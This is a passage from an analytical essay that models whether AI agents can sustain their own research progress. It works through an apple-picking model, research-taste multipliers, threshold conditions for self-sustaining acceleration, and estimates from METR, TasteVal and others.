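The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people pick. The exponentials represent diminishing returns, since each apple takes longer to find as fewer remain.

Take a tree that nobody has touched, with $\lambda = 0.7$, $r_A = 5$ and $r_H = 1$. At first agents are much the better buy, since spending 0.1 units on them finds about 27% of the improvements and spending the same on people finds less than 10%. The advantage shrinks as the low apples run out. A laboratory should switch to people when the next dollar would achieve as much with either, which happens at

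$$\bar{x}_A = \frac{1}{r_A}\ln\frac{\lambda(r_A - r_H)}{(1-\lambda)\,r_H} = \frac{1}{5}\ln\frac{0.7 \times 4}{0.3 \times 1} \approx 0.45.$$

| Spending | Share of improvements left |
|---|---|
| 0.45 on agents | 0.375 |
| 0.89 on agents | 0.308 |
| Unlimited on agents | 0.300 |
| 0.45 on agents, then 0.45 on people | 0.240 |
| 0.89 on people | 0.409 |

People working alone would have needed 0.98 units to get down to 0.375, so the first 0.45 spent on agents replaces more than twice as much human work. The second 0.45 replaces only about 0.2 units of human work.

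### Jumps or a faster pace

In this model, each unit of spending on people finds 63% of the improvements that remain, both before and after the agents have worked. The agents therefore give progress a one-time boost, after which people continue at the same proportional rate as before.

In most other models of AI research, AI either makes each researcher more productive or adds to the number of researchers. Under either assumption, an AI system that never improves still speeds up research for as long as a laboratory uses it. In the apple-picking model, such a system gives a single gain, and the next gain requires a system with a longer reach.

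If a new generation raises $\lambda$ from 0.7 to 0.8, the minimum that agents leave behind falls by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 halves it. Equal increases in reach therefore cut the minimum by a larger share as agents get closer to the human limit, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is zero. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to blur into a fairly smooth curve because companies release new models so often. A quick series of jumps could look just like a lasting acceleration until reach stopped growing.

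The picture changes again if the apples are improvements to AI itself, so that picking them gives the next generation a longer reach. Let $f(\lambda)$ be the density of apples at the agents' current height, and $k$ the extra height that the next generation gains from each unit of apples picked. A small increase in height then leads to another one $k f(\lambda)$ times as large, and progress sustains itself without people if

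$$k\,f(\lambda) > 1.$$

If the product is 0.8, each increase is smaller than the last, and they total only five times the first. If it is 1.2, each increase is a fifth larger than the last, until the agents reach a part of the tree with fewer apples. AI could therefore improve itself for some time using only unoriginal ideas, if enough of them remain undiscovered at each height. Nobody has measured how many remain, and Cunningham and Shetty offer this version only as a proof of concept.

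### How much human work agents can replace

Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of what the agents could do as of March 2026. In their introduction, they put it at about one week of professional work on an already optimised algorithm, but in a later passage they put it at around a month. Both are rough estimates from scattered evidence. For the one-week figure, they cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of between a few days and a bit over a week.

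Some of that evidence comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who let an agent work for about two days on the training program for a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy had missed all of them, but they were mostly adjustments to constants and similar details. The mathematician Terence Tao described a similar pattern in Paul Erdős's unsolved problems. AI had helped to solve about fifty, and then progress slowed with some six hundred left. Tao guessed that the next big advance in AI systems would help solve a few more. If most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October 2026 prove correct, they could be a jump of this kind, though a much larger one than Tao described.

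In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent's capability in dollars, using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent would make equal progress. Above that budget, people make more progress for the same money. In the example above the horizon is about 1.2 units, far more than the 0.45 that a laboratory should spend on agents, because a sensible manager switches to people well before the budget at which their progress would match the agent's.

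METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from the 78th record. From interviews with two experienced contestants, it estimated that another 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and the horizons across all the runs were between zero and $3,000. At $150 an hour, $3,000 buys 20 hours of work, which is closer to a week than a month. The conversion is awkward, because experiments took up 70–90% of the cost in most runs, and METR thinks its agents used them inefficiently. But cheaper experiments would probably not have improved the agents' best speed.

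### Taste as a multiplier

Early forecasts of AGI often considered only compute. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Later forecasts, such as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), also simulate the research process.

In the AI Futures Model, research effort is the rate at which a laboratory gets experiments done, multiplied by its research taste. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software, $T$ taste and $X$ the rate of experiments. Software then improves at a rate of

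$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} \propto \frac{T\,X}{S^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. If AI supplies the taste, better software also raises $T$. Suppose that $T$ grows in proportion to $S^m$ while the supply of chips and the rate of experiments stay fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to $S^{m-\beta}$.

If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, taste improves faster than the remaining problems get harder, so each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before. Forecasters call this a taste-only singularity, because better taste is enough to keep progress accelerating. For example, with $m = 1.2$ and $\beta = 1$, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the first took four months, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into 31 months, but progress would run into physical limits first. With $m = 0.8$ instead, each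 doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

Until recently forecasters had to guess how fast AI's taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the guess with the trend from TasteVal, their benchmark of experimental taste. They found that the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since December 2025, compared with every 15.7 points before. The parameters chosen in August 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, imply a doubling about every 8 points. Over 10,000 simulations, the change had a large effect:

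| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |

The new figures depend on several assumptions:

- The rapid trend since December 2025 continues for as long as the forecast needs it.
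- Taste improves as fast in frontier research, on huge clusters with slow and noisy results, as it does on tasks that fit on one chip.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal does not measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate as the part it does.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters are right.

Jaffe and Sherburn call the results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The trend is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. At the slow end, taste would be improving slightly more slowly than Kokotajlo assumed, and the forecast would move later.

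### When progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask a more general question in their work on recursive self-improvement. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. It requires

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more ECI point. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of $e$. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to 1.

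The threshold is therefore $1/6.5 \approx 0.154$, which means that each ECI point has to make research about 15% more productive. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much. As a rough estimate of the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic staff reported in a survey. It accompanied a rise of about 16 points since February 2025, which gives

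$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09.$$

AI would have had to make the staff nearly 12 times as productive to reach the threshold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even a fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.04. But they think $\varepsilon$ is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest systems add. The threshold could rise too. If research effort is now quadrupling each year because laboratories run so many more agents, while algorithmic efficiency still triples, the threshold is about 0.19.

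The calibration leaves out research taste, which Cunningham and colleagues name as a subject for future work. Jaffe and Sherburn add it. A doubling of taste every 4.6 points makes each unit of experimental compute go further by $\ln 2 / 4.6 \approx 0.151$ per point, just under the threshold. Taste only improves the part of the budget that pays for experiments, $s_E$. More capable AI also improves the part that pays for running AI researchers, $s_K$, at a rate $\gamma$ that Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. Together the two effects meet the condition if

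$$0.151\,s_E + \gamma\,s_K > 0.154.$$

The value of $\gamma$ needed depends heavily on whether the laboratory still pays people to do research:

| Human researchers | Experiments | AI researchers | $\gamma$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.16 |
| None | 95% | 5% | 0.21 |
| A third of spending | 10% | 57% | 0.24 |
| A third of spending | 30% | 37% | 0.30 |
| A third of spending | 50% | 17% | 0.47 |

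A fully automated laboratory would meet the condition over most of the plausible range of $\gamma$. A laboratory that still spends a third of its budget on people would not meet it at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. By every estimate, OpenAI spent well above that share on experiments in 2024, so the last row is the closest to how laboratories have worked so far. If people remain necessary because they supply the original ideas, this model gives no self-sustaining acceleration under those conditions, however well AI chooses experiments.

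The calculation also assumes that $\gamma$ excludes experimental taste. If $\gamma$ included it, the calculation would count the same benefit twice. The result depends on TasteVal's trend, which is uncertain. If taste doubles only every 8.8 points, a fully automated laboratory that splits its budget equally needs a $\gamma$ of 0.23 instead of 0.16.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* puts the initial speedup from AI fully automating AI research at between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. It gives a 60% chance that progress then accelerates further. Acceleration requires its measure of the returns to software research to exceed 1, and it puts that measure between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

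### Testing the ceiling

The apple-picking model holds only if agents have a ceiling that more spending can't raise. They seem to have one in the speedrun. METR concluded that autonomous agents hadn't dramatically changed progress there, and Prime Intellect's agents needed new human records to keep improving. Public discoveries in other fields partly fit this pattern. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and nothing dramatic in optimisation. But laboratories may be keeping their best optimisations secret.

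TasteVal is evidence against a low ceiling. On four of its tasks, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts, and for less money, at every budget Jaffe and Sherburn observed, so the curves for people and AI never crossed and the expenditure horizon was undefined. Jaffe and Sherburn also saw no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models with more computing time. METR notes that if the same became true across frontier research, AI research would count as automated by many definitions.

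These results don't necessarily conflict. TasteVal gives each contestant a new problem whose easy improvements haven't been found yet, while hundreds of people had already worked on the NanoGPT code or the research behind it. In the apple-picking example, agents stay ahead of people until both have spent 1.2 units, and the TasteVal experts may have stopped before that point. METR's best agents also ran on models that do much worse on TasteVal than Opus 5.5. Running Opus 5.5 on the speedrun until it stops finding improvements would be a more direct test of the ceiling.

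A permanent ceiling at the level of early 2026 is already hard to defend, because Opus 4.8 found real improvements in the speedrun and GPT-5 found none. But it is plausible that each generation of models has its own ceiling, which may rise quickly while gains come from tuning and recombination, then more slowly once they require inventions like Muon. TasteVal can't rule this out, because none of the submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn checked contained an invention. They warn that the trend may slow if further gains require more original ideas.

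The apple-picking model also omits some ways people and agents help each other. A human invention can create new low apples, as when a new optimizer has settings nobody has tuned yet. Agents can also make people faster, and METR did not measure what they achieve together. These omissions make AI look less useful than it is. The model also has no separate limit on compute for experiments, which makes agents look more useful than they are.

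### Testing the growth of taste

The assumption about choosing problems is the hardest one in the AI Futures Model to check. How much it matters depends on how the skills combine. If experimental taste and skill at choosing problems simply multiply, people could keep choosing the problems while AI improved the experiments, and progress could still accelerate. But people would have to choose good problems faster and faster, and the time they need to decide would eventually limit progress, as it did in the 100-hour project.

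If AI does both jobs and overall taste behaves like an average, slow progress in choosing problems holds back overall taste more. Suppose overall taste is the geometric mean of the two skills. If experimental taste doubles every 4.6 ECI points and skill at choosing problems doesn't improve, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo's original assumption, so TasteVal's result would move the forecast for superintelligence later instead of earlier. To match the original assumption, skill at choosing problems would have to double at least every 31 points, which would take a little over two years at the recent pace of ECI growth.

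A little evidence suggests that the skills improve together. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests with a hidden score, the compute multiplier rose more than ninefold between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, compared with eightfold when the score was visible. But the comparison is small, and working out a measure of success is much easier than deciding what is worth studying. In Kirgis and colleagues' projects, good engineering and reasonable first hypotheses didn't help agents recover when their plans failed.

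Spending more compute on reasoning might make up for some missing judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep reasoning between experiments. It needed 1.38 times less experimental compute than the ordinary version but cost 53% more in total. The interval for the compute saving runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. This version wrote down predictions before each experiment and decided in advance what would make it stop early, both habits that a good supervisor teaches.

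Some forecasts of rapid automation don't depend on AI having exceptional research taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Kwa, extends current trends in compute, algorithms and automation without assuming that AI ever writes all the code or develops superhuman taste. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most of its simulations research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. If those trends continue and the remaining human work doesn't become a bottleneck, a lack of originality would probably have to last well into the 2030s to prevent very large changes.

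### Fast and slow fields

Progress may also accelerate only in some parts of AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test, and further progress then depends on the rest. Amdahl's law applies here too. If two necessary processes each use half of a laboratory's compute, eliminating the compute used by one only halves the total. Some components are also near a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become only twice as fast.

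A past acceleration doesn't prove that AI is driving its own progress either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. People developed those models, so the acceleration looks more like the result of one human advance than of AI speeding up its own development.

If the loop becomes self-sustaining, Cunningham and colleagues think it will probably happen first in narrow capabilities such as programming, games and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI systems could solve famous mathematical problems and advance computational chemistry enough to produce new materials, while messier fields improve slowly. But narrow progress could also spread. A system trying to improve its benchmark score might find an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating itself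 after release. People say AGI still needs ideas like this, and the system would have found one without anyone setting it up to look for it.
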